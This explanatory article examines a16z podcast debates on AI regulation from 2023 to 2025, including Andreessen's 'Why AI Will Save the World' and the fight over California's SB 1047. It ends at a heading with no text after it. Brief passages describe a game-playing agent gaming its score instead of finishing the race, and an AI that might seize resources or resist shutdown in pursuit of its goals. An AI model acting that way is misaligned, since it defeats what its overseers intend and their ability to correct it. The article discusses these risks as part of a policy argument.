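# AI policy on the Andreessen Horowitz podcasts, 2023–2025

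## The shows, their hosts and the firm's stake in AI policy

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009, and its name is usually shortened to a16z, for the sixteen letters between the first A and the last z. The firm uses money from large investors to buy shares in young technology companies, and profits if they grow. It also runs a network of podcasts. Since 2023, Andreessen, Horowitz and their colleagues have used some of these shows to argue about how governments should treat artificial intelligence (AI). They have argued against requiring developers to get a license, against SB 1047 (a 2024 California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models) and against people who warn that AI could cause human extinction.

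### Some terms from the dispute

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out, or suffers a collapse from which it never recovers. Some researchers think AI could cause this if a system far more capable than people pursued goals nobody intended and people couldn't stop it. Others worry more about a terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen. Speakers on the a16z shows call people who take such possibilities seriously "doomers". The word is derogatory and covers people who agree on rather little. Some want to halt the development of stronger AI, while others would settle for a law that makes companies publish their safety plans. "Safety advocates" is a more neutral name for people and groups who want legal or technical precautions against catastrophe.

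Effective altruism also comes up often. It is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some concluded that preventing an AI catastrophe deserved a large share of both, and donors from the movement have funded a lot of AI safety research and advocacy. Many safety advocates have no connection to the movement, so its name is a poor shorthand for all of them.

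A licensing regime requires developers to get government permission before building or releasing a model. A law can impose testing or reporting duties without requiring a license.

In these debates, "open-source AI" means models whose weights (the numbers, often billions of them, set during training) anyone can download, run and modify. Stricter definitions also require the training data and code, and people who use them call these models "open-weight" instead. A startup can build on such a model without asking its developer for anything. Safety advocates worry because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are released.

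### Three shows and the people on them

a16z advertises "a dozen shows" on its network page, and AI policy comes up mainly on three of them.

The a16z Podcast is the main show and covers technology in general, including AI, energy, genomics and space. Steph Smith, whom a16z credited as host in its older episode notes, presented many of the 2023 and 2024 episodes. By December 2025 the firm was calling the podcast The a16z Show and listing Erik Torenberg as host. On The Ben & Marc Show, the firm's two founders discuss business, culture and politics, sometimes with a guest. AI + a16z is more technical and features interviews with engineers and company founders. Derrick Harris presented its early episodes, often with the a16z investor Anjney Midha. The firm often runs the same recording on two shows.

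Besides the founders and Midha, the other regular speaker on AI policy is Martin Casado, a general partner (one of the firm's senior investors). Matt Perault and Collin McCune of the policy staff also appear. Perault, the head of AI policy, worked on policy at Facebook and then ran a technology policy center at the University of North Carolina. McCune leads the firm's work with government. They presented the firm's "Little Tech" agenda, its program on behalf of startups, in an episode of 6 September 2025.

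AI policy is a small part of what the podcasts cover. a16z lists about 250 episodes of the main show for 2023 to 2025, and roughly a dozen, or about one in twenty, have titles about AI law, AI policy or open models. The others cover subjects such as mortgages, drones, longevity and the founding of Tinder. Counting titles is crude and misses at least one important episode, "AI Will Save The World" (16 June 2023), in which Andreessen set out his argument against AI regulation. Even a generous recount would leave policy well behind product launches and advice for founders. The founders' own program has a similar mix. a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show Podcast* lists some thirty episodes from August 2023 to November 2025. Only one title, that of 5 November 2024, mentions AI policy, though several others are about politics.

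### Torenberg and Turpentine

Torenberg had ties to the firm long before it hired him. He helped build Product Hunt, a website where people find new apps, and a16z invested in it in 2014. He later founded On Deck, a community for people starting companies, and the venture fund Village Global, and he invested early in Scale AI, according to *Erik Torenberg*, his profile on a16z's site. Andreessen says the two have talked nearly every day since 2019, mostly in group chats, it seems.

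Turpentine, Torenberg's podcast company, made shows for particular professions and industries. Its shows included Moment of Zen, a talk show Torenberg co-hosted about technology and politics, including AI. Another, The Cognitive Revolution, covered only AI. Nathan Labenz hosted it, with Torenberg as co-host, and interviewed researchers and company founders at length. Labenz is enthusiastic about new AI products but worries about whether people can control future AI systems. Before the sale, he had Casado on the show for a debate.

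*Introducing Erik Torenberg* (Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025) announced on 21 April 2025 that a16z was buying Turpentine. The firm got the podcast network and a private social network for founders, and Torenberg became a general partner to make investments and help lead the firm's "media and network initiatives". The announcement gives no price, but it explains the purchase by noting that a16z had long described itself, perhaps half in jest, as "a media company that monetizes via investing". Andreessen also credited Torenberg with a part in "facilitating the vibe shift", presumably meaning the change in Silicon Valley's politics.

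The main show then grew quickly, from 18 episodes in the first four months of 2025 to about 80 in the last four, by the dates in a16z's list. Many of the additions were recordings of a16z partners on other people's podcasts, so original material grew less. The founders thought the medium carried political weight. In *New Media*, a July episode, Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg (2025) discussed why podcasters rather than pundits now set the agenda.

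The Cognitive Revolution belonged to the network that a16z bought, and a16z has required it to carry a legal notice about the acquisition, but it did not become an outlet for the firm's opinions. In its mid-2025 interview with Perault, *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Labenz told listeners that he was "solely responsible for all content", including the choice of guests and questions. He added that nobody had pressed or paid him to invite Perault. He had sent the questions in advance and let Perault ask for cuts, as he does with every guest, and he said that the cuts removed nothing meaningful.

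Labenz's word is the main evidence for this, but the interview supports him. He told his audience that he was more worried than Perault about companies doing secret research with powerful models, and he spent much of the hour pressing the point. As late as June 2026, the feed for *The Cognitive Revolution* credited both Torenberg and Labenz and placed the show in the Turpentine network, but feed descriptions can be out of date, so this is weak evidence of who ran the show or the network at the time. The two talked on the a16z show in October 2025 (Labenz and Torenberg 2025, *Is AI Slowing Down?*), and Labenz has rebroadcast at least one of Torenberg's episodes. Labenz's opinions are his own and do not represent a16z's position.

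The same caution applies, less strongly, to the firm's own programs. a16z's podcast pages carry a notice that the views expressed are those of individual staff members and not of the firm. The notice is standard legal language, and it is hard to take at face value when the speaker is one of the firm's founders or its head of AI policy. However, a guest's remark on an a16z show still represents only the guest's view.

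### The firm's money, and its answer

a16z has a large financial interest in the laws its partners discuss. The clearest statement comes from the firm itself. In a letter of 2 August 2024 opposing SB 1047, a16z (2024) told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it had over $35 billion in committed capital (money that investors have promised to its funds) and that those funds held stakes in "nearly 100 AI development firms". It called itself a leading investor in startups and in open-source developers. It also wrote that several companies it had funded had each received well over $100 million from investors to pay for training models. That figure matters because $100 million in training costs was one of the lines at which the bill's duties began. So some of the companies in a16z's portfolio stood a real chance of falling under the law.

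The firm also has a financial stake in at least one guest's company. On 11 December 2023 the a16z Podcast ran "Safety in Numbers: Keeping AI Open", in which Midha talked with Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, a French AI company that releases open models. a16z is one of Mistral's main backers. The show notes do warn listeners that the firm may hold investments in the companies discussed.

Perault answers that the firm's interest aligns with the public's. He told Labenz that an a16z fund lasts ten years, while a Facebook employee would typically earn a grant of shares over four. If AI products boomed and then collapsed a year later because they had hurt people, he said, "we're not going to get the economic returns we're aiming to get". In his view, people have to like the tools and feel safe with them, so a16z wants some regulation. Its slogan is to leave development alone and regulate harmful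 use, but Perault complained that people stop listening after the first half.

This argument works fairly well for ordinary harms. If an AI tutor gives children dangerous advice, parents stop paying for it, and the shareholder loses money well within ten years. The argument works much less well for the disasters safety advocates have in mind. A fund can't lose more than it invested, however much damage everyone else suffers, and a small chance of an enormous catastrophe barely changes its expected return. The ten-year horizon also doesn't settle which rules would make products safe, and on that question Perault was frank about the firm's business interest. He said rules that assume only a handful of companies will build the most advanced models are bad for a16z because "that means we can't invest in startups to grow".

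Because a16z has a stake in AI policy, the factual claims on its shows need checking against other evidence, especially claims about what a law would cost startups. The stake doesn't show that the firm's arguments are wrong. The large AI companies also have interests of their own, which a16z's speakers often bring up.

### Who gets invited

The guests hold a wider range of policy views than the firm does. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, is among the closest to a16z. He joined Andreessen, Horowitz and Torenberg on 3 November 2025, and a16z crypto also ran the conversation on its own show. On the episode page, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), the firm wrote that the speakers "expose the regulatory capture playbook being pushed by certain AI companies", wording that treats the charge as already proven. Regulatory capture means companies bending rules to their own advantage,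 for instance to keep out competitors.

Two weeks later, on 17 November, Torenberg hosted a very different conversation, a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025). His guests were Shear, who co-founded the video site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, and Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind. Labenz rebroadcast the episode on The Cognitive Revolution as *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*. In his summary, Shear argued that most work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, aims at steering and control. Shear thought this was fine if an AI is only a tool, but close to slavery if it is a being with values and perhaps experiences of its own. He takes the dangers of AI seriously, but this argument doesn't imply a position on SB 1047.

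Some of the best-known examples of openness date from 2026, after the main run of policy episodes. *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, which a16z posted on 9 April, is a debate that first ran on the firm's crypto podcast. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants society to favor technologies that help defenders. His opponent, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, helped start "effective accelerationism", a movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Ryan Greenblatt, whom a16z introduced as chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, was the guest on 29 August. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought existential risk from AI to a wide readership, followed on 11 October. The show also ran "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet" (27 July) and "The Case Against an AI Pause" (24 September).

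Critics and people worried about AI had also appeared earlier. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, was on the podcast in January 2020, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took part in two episodes in September 2023. Legislators who wanted to regulate the largest developers are harder to find. a16z's guest list for 2023 to 2025 includes Todd Young, a Republican senator who talked with Casado in April 2024 about why America should lead in AI investment, but not Wiener or Alex Bores, the New York assembly member behind a comparable bill called the RAISE Act. Bores was Labenz's guest on The Cognitive Revolution.

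## 2023: Andreessen's case that fear of AI is misplaced

Andreessen made his case in writing before he made it on a podcast. On 6 June 2023 a16z posted his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which runs to nearly 7,000 words. Three weeks earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a Senate subcommittee that an agency should license the most capable AI models. Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

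Casado interviewed Andreessen the day after the essay appeared, and the a16z Podcast ran the conversation on 16 June as *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023). The interview was friendly, and Casado opens it by calling the essay perhaps his favorite piece ever. a16z reissued the episode in January 2026, so the firm presumably still stands by it.

A day before the Casado episode, Torenberg's talk show, Moment of Zen, released *Marc Andreessen and Anton Troynikov on Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an hour of live audio from Twitter Spaces. Troynikov founded Chroma, an AI database company. He and Andreessen covered much of the same ground as the Casado episode but spent more time on geopolitics. By the show's rough timestamps, they spent almost five minutes on China's national strategy and forty seconds on what the government should do. A selected audience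 of AI entrepreneurs and engineers, including Verdon under his online name Beff Jezos, asked questions.

### A tool with no motives

Andreessen starts from the claim that smarter people do better at almost everything, from school and health to settling conflicts. He argues that AI can extend human intelligence, so every child could have a tutor, and every scientist and political leader a capable assistant. He concludes that developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation". In this account, AI is still a tool, a computer program that people own and control.

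Andreessen sees AI as code, so he rejects fears that it will cause human extinction. Animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them to. A program has no such history, so he thinks it has no reason to want anything, including anybody's death. He calls the fear "a profound category error" and writes that AI will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He has kept to this view, and in the show notes to Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, a16z again credits him with the idea that AI is best understood as code.

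Andreessen has a point about the killer robots in films. An AI doesn't inherit an animal's drives, and anyone who expects it to seek power should explain why. Safety advocates have an explanation that doesn't require the AI to be alive. Buterin (2023) gave a short version that November in *My techno-optimism*. Whatever goal a very capable system has, it will probably do better with more resources and some protection against being switched off. The Earth holds plenty of resources, and people are a predictable threat to the system's safety, so it could do them great harm without hating them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps. Buterin added that nobody knows how to give an AI a goal of protecting people that would hold up in unexpected situations.

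Small versions of this problem were known well before 2023. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program circled a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and never finished the race. Its boat caught fire and rammed other boats, but it still scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average. The program had no motive in Andreessen's sense, but it was trained to maximize a score that poorly represented what the researchers wanted.

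So the "no motive" argument doesn't refute the claim that a system can do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it. Andreessen could have argued that the boat hurt nobody, that engineers fix such faults when they find them, and that such a fault is a long way from causing extinction. Buterin calls the extinction story "a speculative hypothesis" and warns against stories with many steps. But he thinks the hypothesis deserves some worry because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He also cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. A survey is weak evidence about an unprecedented event, but this one is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's description of the fear as superstition.

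Andreessen also calls the extinction view "non-scientific". He asks what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These are good questions. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether a model resists being shut down in the middle of a task. Andreessen offers no comparable test for his prediction that AI will never have goals.

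The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone. He still objects that Andreessen keeps changing his description of AI, calling it "infinitely compassionate" when discussing benefits but treating it as mere code when discussing risks. Andreessen also predicts that AI will become "the control layer for everything in the world", and a fault in such a system would be much more serious than a fault in a household appliance.

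### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the push to regulate AI with an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote in 1983 about laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked them too, because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Andreessen applies the idea to Prohibition and then to AI. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation shielded them from startups and open-source AI. He suspects that many apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, since universities and nonprofits pay them "to be doomers".

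Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He writes that those banks are now much larger. The example is weaker than it sounds, because some of the growth came before the law, as when JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008. The banks also lobbied against large parts of the bill, and their later size doesn't show that they got the law they wanted.

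The theory is right that a large company can ask for rules that it can afford and its smaller competitors can't, and Altman's request for licensing made it reasonable to suspect this motive. Legislators should ask who gains from a bill, but the answer doesn't settle whether the danger the bill addresses is real, just as a bootlegger's profits don't settle whether alcohol is harmful.

Andreessen partly concedes this. He writes that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and promises to take the arguments on their merits. Yet about half of his discussion of extinction concerns motives. He suggests that AI developers who voice fears are boasting about the importance of their work. He calls concern about AI risk a cult, and supports this by inserting his own words into Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming upheaval that will transform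 society. He also associates safety advocates with airstrikes on data centers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had proposed these as a last resort for enforcing an international ban, but Jacobs points out that Yudkowsky is about as extreme as critics of AI get.

Jacobs also followed the link Andreessen gave to support his claim that universities pay people to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project whose researchers had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

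If a salary is a reason to discount a researcher's warnings about AI, Andreessen's reassurances are open to the same objection, because his firm invests in AI startups. It put money into 18 of them in 2022 and at least ten in 2023, according to figures from The Information cited by TIME. These financial interests don't show who is right about AI.

### Markets, open models and China

Andreessen's remedy is competition. He says large companies and startups should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", without government protection for large companies or subsidies for startups, and that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. He expects competition to prevent a cartel and push prices down until everyone can afford the technology. He answers concerns about inequality the same way, arguing that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to the whole world.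 On jobs, he argues that machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and the new demand creates new work at higher wages.

A lot of historical evidence supports the argument about jobs, but the adjustment can be slow. British workers' real wages grew little for decades early in the Industrial Revolution, while output per worker rose. It's also less clear what happens if machines can do the new jobs too. Andreessen answers that prices would then fall to nearly zero, creating "a material utopia". This leaves open how people without wages or shares in the machines would pay for anything that still had a price.

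Andreessen dismisses worries about hate speech and misinformation. He argues that any system for restricting AI's output will keep expanding until it becomes political censorship, as he thinks happened on social media. He also wrongly claims that people worried about extinction use the term "AI safety", while those worried about social harms use "AI alignment". Researchers concerned with extinction had been using "alignment" for their own work for years.

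Of the five risks he lists, Andreessen accepts only one, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He points out that hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, and he wants governments and companies to use AI for defense. This was an early form of the firm's slogan about regulating use and leaving development alone. Buterin agrees about defense but doubts that markets will supply enough of it by themselves. He notes that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it in the Montreal Protocol. In his view, people have to choose which technologies to speed up, because pursuing profit won't always lead to the right ones.

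China is the danger Andreessen takes most seriously. He writes that its government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that system abroad, so the United States and its allies must win. He borrows the phrase "We win, they lose" from Ronald Reagan's Cold War formula.

This fits poorly with the rest of the plan. A model that anyone can download is also available in China. Andreessen writes that AI "is like air" and that no free society could contain it, which makes it hard to see how one country could keep it from another. He could reply that the United States would still gain if the world built on American models, and he does want American AI to dominate even inside China. But that would be a contest over market share and influence, and winning it wouldn't stop the Chinese government from using AI on its own citizens. Buterin also fears AI in the hands of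 a dictatorship, but not only in China. He writes that if OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, a political elite of 500 might be able to control a whole country.

### The manifesto and the cost of delay

In October 2023 Andreessen extended the argument from AI to all technology in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Fortune (2023) called it "a political-economic tract" defending endless growth and libertarian capitalism, and quoted his claim that people will always be "the masters of technology". The manifesto lists ideas he considers enemies of progress, including existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle (the rule that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe).

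Andreessen's main new argument about AI was moral. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder".

Andreessen and Horowitz discussed the manifesto on The Ben & Marc Show, in a recording that a16z reissued on 1 January 2026. In the transcript, StationLM's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), Andreessen is more moderate than in print. He says he isn't a utopian and that people have used nearly every technology for harm as well as good, but he thinks pessimists tend to make increasingly drastic demands. The founders also return to the bootleggers. Andreessen says big companies that ask for regulation want barriers to competition "100% of the time", and the founders name open-source AI as one of the best ways to break up monopolies.

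Their main example of the harm caution can do is nuclear power. Andreessen calls the decision to "essentially ban" it the biggest policy mistake of his lifetime. There is a good case that fear of accidents led countries to burn more coal, which kills far more people through air pollution. But the founders overstate it when they say that American regulators had approved no new reactors in 40 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012, and one began commercial operation in July 2023. Nuclear plants still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity.

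When he argues that markets spread technology to the poor, Andreessen also wrongly says that more people have smartphones and internet access than have electricity at home. By the usual international estimates, about nine in ten people had electricity in 2023 and about two thirds used the internet.

The claim that delay causes deaths is harder to dismiss, and Buterin accepts much of it. He points to the enormous rise in life expectancy over the past century and calls the cost of even a decade's delay "incredibly high". He makes an exception for AI because he thinks it may be a new kind of mind that overtakes people, and because extinction would leave nobody alive to recover.

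Rough arithmetic shows that the case for delaying AI depends on how much delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a year's delay in AI meant another full year of those deaths, which surely greatly overstates the harm. Sixty million is 0.75 percent of the world's eight billion people, so the delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Someone who puts the whole risk near zero, as Andreessen does, will think any delay does far more harm than good. Someone who accepts the survey's 5 to 10 percent might favor waiting, but only if researchers would use the extra year to make AI safer. Calling delay murder assumes that the risk is negligible, which is the point in dispute.

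### The "black box" letter

Andreessen's assurance that people control AI depends partly on how well they understand it. Training sets a model's weights, but nobody can tell from them why the model gave a particular answer, which is known as the "black box" problem. In a November 2023 letter to President Biden about his new executive order on AI, Casado and others claimed that recent advances had "resolved" this problem. The claim was false, and Casado later withdrew it. If it had been true, it would have greatly helped the case for open-source AI, because anyone who downloaded a model could have checked how it worked.

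It is still false three years later, although researchers have made progress. Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. His team has shifted from trying to fully explain models to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

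## 2024: The campaign against California's SB 1047

In 2024 a16z's speakers turned from AI regulation in general to one bill, California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024.

### What the bill required

SB 1047 put duties on the developers of very large and expensive models, which it called "covered models". By early June 2024, a new model qualified if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. An operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total is a rough measure of a model's scale. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about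 a tenth of the 10^26 threshold.

The bill would have required developers to protect a covered model against theft, have a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests, all before training began. Before releasing the model, they would have had to check whether it could cause "critical harm". That meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar severity. They couldn't have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Developers would have judged these risks themselves and wouldn't have needed a license. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

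Legislators amended the bill repeatedly, so the accuracy of a claim about it can depend on when the claim was made. The table compares the bill's text at three dates. "Fine-tuning" means training an existing model further.

| | 6 June (a16z's episode) | 2 August (a16z's letter) | Late August (final bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
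| Penalty for lying in a safety certificate | Criminal (perjury) | Criminal (perjury) | Civil |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | Copies on computers that it or a cloud operator controls | "A covered model", plus derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Size of a new covered model | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Same | Same |
| Fine-tuning that makes someone a developer | Over 25% of the original model's FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing over $10 million |

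### The episode and the letters

The California Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. On 6 June a16z released a podcast episode about it, Midha and Harris's *California's Senate Bill 1047* (2024). On 19 June it posted an edited text of the conversation, Midha's *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). Harris, an a16z editor, asked the questions, and nobody on the episode defended the bill. Midha said that the bill had "blindsided" founders and investors. He asked listeners to read it, call their Assembly member to make the case for a no vote, and argue against it online.

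On 1 July Wiener replied to a16z and to Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups and had organized its own letter against the bill. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) wrote that he had sought Y Combinator's advice in 2023 and was still waiting for detailed proposals from either firm. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, answered on 2 August. His letter was more careful than the podcast and added legal arguments, such as the claim that the bill violated the US Constitution by burdening trade between states.

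The two sides also disagreed about whether companies could avoid the law by moving out of California, as Midha predicted they would. Wiener said it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. a16z answered that the bill's text didn't mention doing business in California. It also argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its border, but no court ever had to decide the question.

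On 27 September, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). The analysis examined four claims that opponents had made about the bill, and a16z had made or defended a version of each.

### Did developers have to prove that a model was safe?

Midha told listeners that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the harms in the bill, and asked how anyone could prove a negative. Nobody could prove that, but the bill didn't require it. The text of 5 June, the day before the episode came out, required "reasonable assurance", which "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

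That version of SB 1047 let developers avoid most duties if they certified, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The exemption was optional, but the Assembly committee also found it confusing and removed it later that month.

In his letter, Wiener described the duty as a safety evaluation, which the large AI companies had already publicly promised to carry out. He did not address the word "prove". By August a16z had dropped the claim. Ramaswamy quoted the clause about certainty and complained that the bill gave no guidance on what "reasonable assurance" meant if it fell short of certainty. That is a fair objection to a vague standard, but it contradicts what Midha had told listeners.

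Brookings called the "prove" claim a misrepresentation, but thought the claim had probably helped get the phrase removed. The final bill required "reasonable care", a standard courts have applied for centuries. Brookings expected the change to make the law more predictable and somewhat less demanding.

### Did developers risk prison?

a16z's warnings about jail had some basis in the bill. The June text required a company's chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The introduction to a16z's edited text described this fairly, warning that a developer who misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new state agency could go to jail. In the interview, Midha exaggerated the risk, saying that developers would face criminal liability "when downstream users do something bad" and that no rational founder would risk jail to advance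 the field. Y Combinator's letter exaggerated it more, claiming that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," Wiener wrote, and neither are wrong predictions about what a model will do. Ramaswamy largely accepted this definition, but replied that officers would have to swear to estimates of how likely and how severe a disaster might be, and might face charges for leaving out some remote possibility. That seems unlikely, since failing to think of a risk isn't lying about it. His better argument was that lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates nearly useless.

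Brookings agreed with Wiener about the law and added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even less often. It also reported a worry that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, and it left open whether a criminal penalty was appropriate. The August amendments replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one.

Midha proposed "zero liability at the model layer", which goes well beyond stopping SB 1047. As Wiener pointed out, people harmed by a model can already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. a16z answered that contracts between developers and users often prevent negligence claims for purely financial losses. But the victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer, and their losses wouldn't be purely financial.

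### Would the shutdown rule have ended open-source AI?

If a developer must be able to shut down every copy of a model, it can't release the weights, because other people will run them on their own computers. Y Combinator and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, both made this argument. Midha argued more broadly that "legal risks" would completely crush open-source AI research in the United States.

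The shutdown argument was wrong when the episode came out, because the bill's text at the time applied only to computers controlled by the developer or by a company running a computing cluster. The Assembly committee then rewrote the rule to reassure open-source developers, but made it less clear. The new version, published on 20 June, covered the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and any derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the condition about control applied only to the derivatives. Eleven days later, Wiener wrote that the amendment had made the exemption for released models "crystal clear". Ramaswamy replied that, as written, the rule covered every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not".

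a16z had a case about the wording. Brookings found the text ambiguous because the condition that the developer have control applied to derivatives, which included unmodified copies, but not to "a covered model." The committee's analysis makes the intention clear, but a careful reader could have worried about the wording for about two months, until the final amendments added the missing words.

Midha's broader point about legal risk also holds up better than the claim about shutdowns. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a model after others modified it, unless they had trained it much further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection itself doubted that any developer could manage this. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but the company said its models' behavior began to change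 after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Brookings noted that people could remove the safeguards from the best open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous one was careless.

The newsletter Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out that some criticisms concerned provisions that were no longer in the bill, but said it "really could discourage companies from releasing large open-weight models". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener held that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks before release without unduly burdening open models. The bill put no duties on the developers of smaller open models. People who think the largest models may help to kill thousands of people will probably want companies to hesitate before releasing the weights, while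 people who think those models are harmless will see only a loss to startups and researchers.

### Did the bill apply to startups?

Harris said in the episode that the Macintosh G4, an Apple computer from the 1990s, had enough computing power to count as a national security threat under the bill. This was wrong by many orders of magnitude, but Midha called it "a great historical example".

The bill's threshold was a total of 10^26 operations in a training run, but Harris had described it as a speed, in operations per second. A G4 could do roughly 10^9 operations per second, so it would need 10^17 seconds, or about three billion years, to reach the threshold. Even an iPhone 14, at the 15.8 trillion operations per second that a16z cited in its letter, would need about 200,000 years. The comparison seems to come from the export controls of the 1990s, which did restrict computers by speed. SB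 1047 also had a speed threshold for computing clusters whose operators had to check their customers, but it was 10^20 operations per second, a hundred billion times the speed of a G4.

Midha also argued that the threshold would soon cover small developers, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. This argument made more sense in May, when the bill also covered smaller models that performed as well as a 10^26 FLOP model would have in 2024. By the time of the episode, a model had to pass both the FLOP threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, so falling prices would have taken models out of the bill. If a run of just over 10^26 FLOP cost just over $100 million and prices then halved, the same run would cost about $50 million and the bill would no longer apply to it. A developer would need to do about twice as much computing to reach the cost threshold again. The Assembly committee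 worried about this, noting that legislators might have to lower the cost threshold if 10^26 FLOP models became cheap and proved dangerous.

Midha dismissed the dollar figure on the grounds that nobody knew whether it included salaries, data or earlier training runs. The bill's text partly resolved this, since it counted the cost of computing power at average cloud prices.

Wiener wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". Ramaswamy had three replies to this, and they vary in quality:

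- Some startups in a16z's portfolio had raised enough to cross the $100 million line, so Wiener's statement was too neat. But raising $100 million isn't the same as spending it on one training run, and a company that can do that can probably afford to write a safety protocol.
- Training runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the threshold would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. However, a16z also wrote that three existing models already exceeded "this threshold", and there it was using the wrong number. It compared the models' original training with the 3 × 10^25 FLOP line, which applied only to fine-tuning. By Wiener's account, no publicly released model had reached 10^26.
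- Fine-tuned models had separate rules with no dollar minimum. This was true on 2 August, and it was a real gap, because the cost of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would keep falling. Legislators then added the $10 million minimum.

Ramaswamy overstated the law's reach over fine-tuning when he wrote that it would apply to anyone who "modifies [a covered model] in any way". The bill defined a developer as someone who trained or fine-tuned a model with a large amount of computing power, which a startup adapting an open model for its customers would rarely use. Brookings said that a16z had misconstrued this definition, and that the idea that the bill covered small businesses, startups and academics was perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation of it. Brookings was right about nearly all startups, but it did not address the lack of a dollar minimum.

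### The same bill on The Cognitive Revolution

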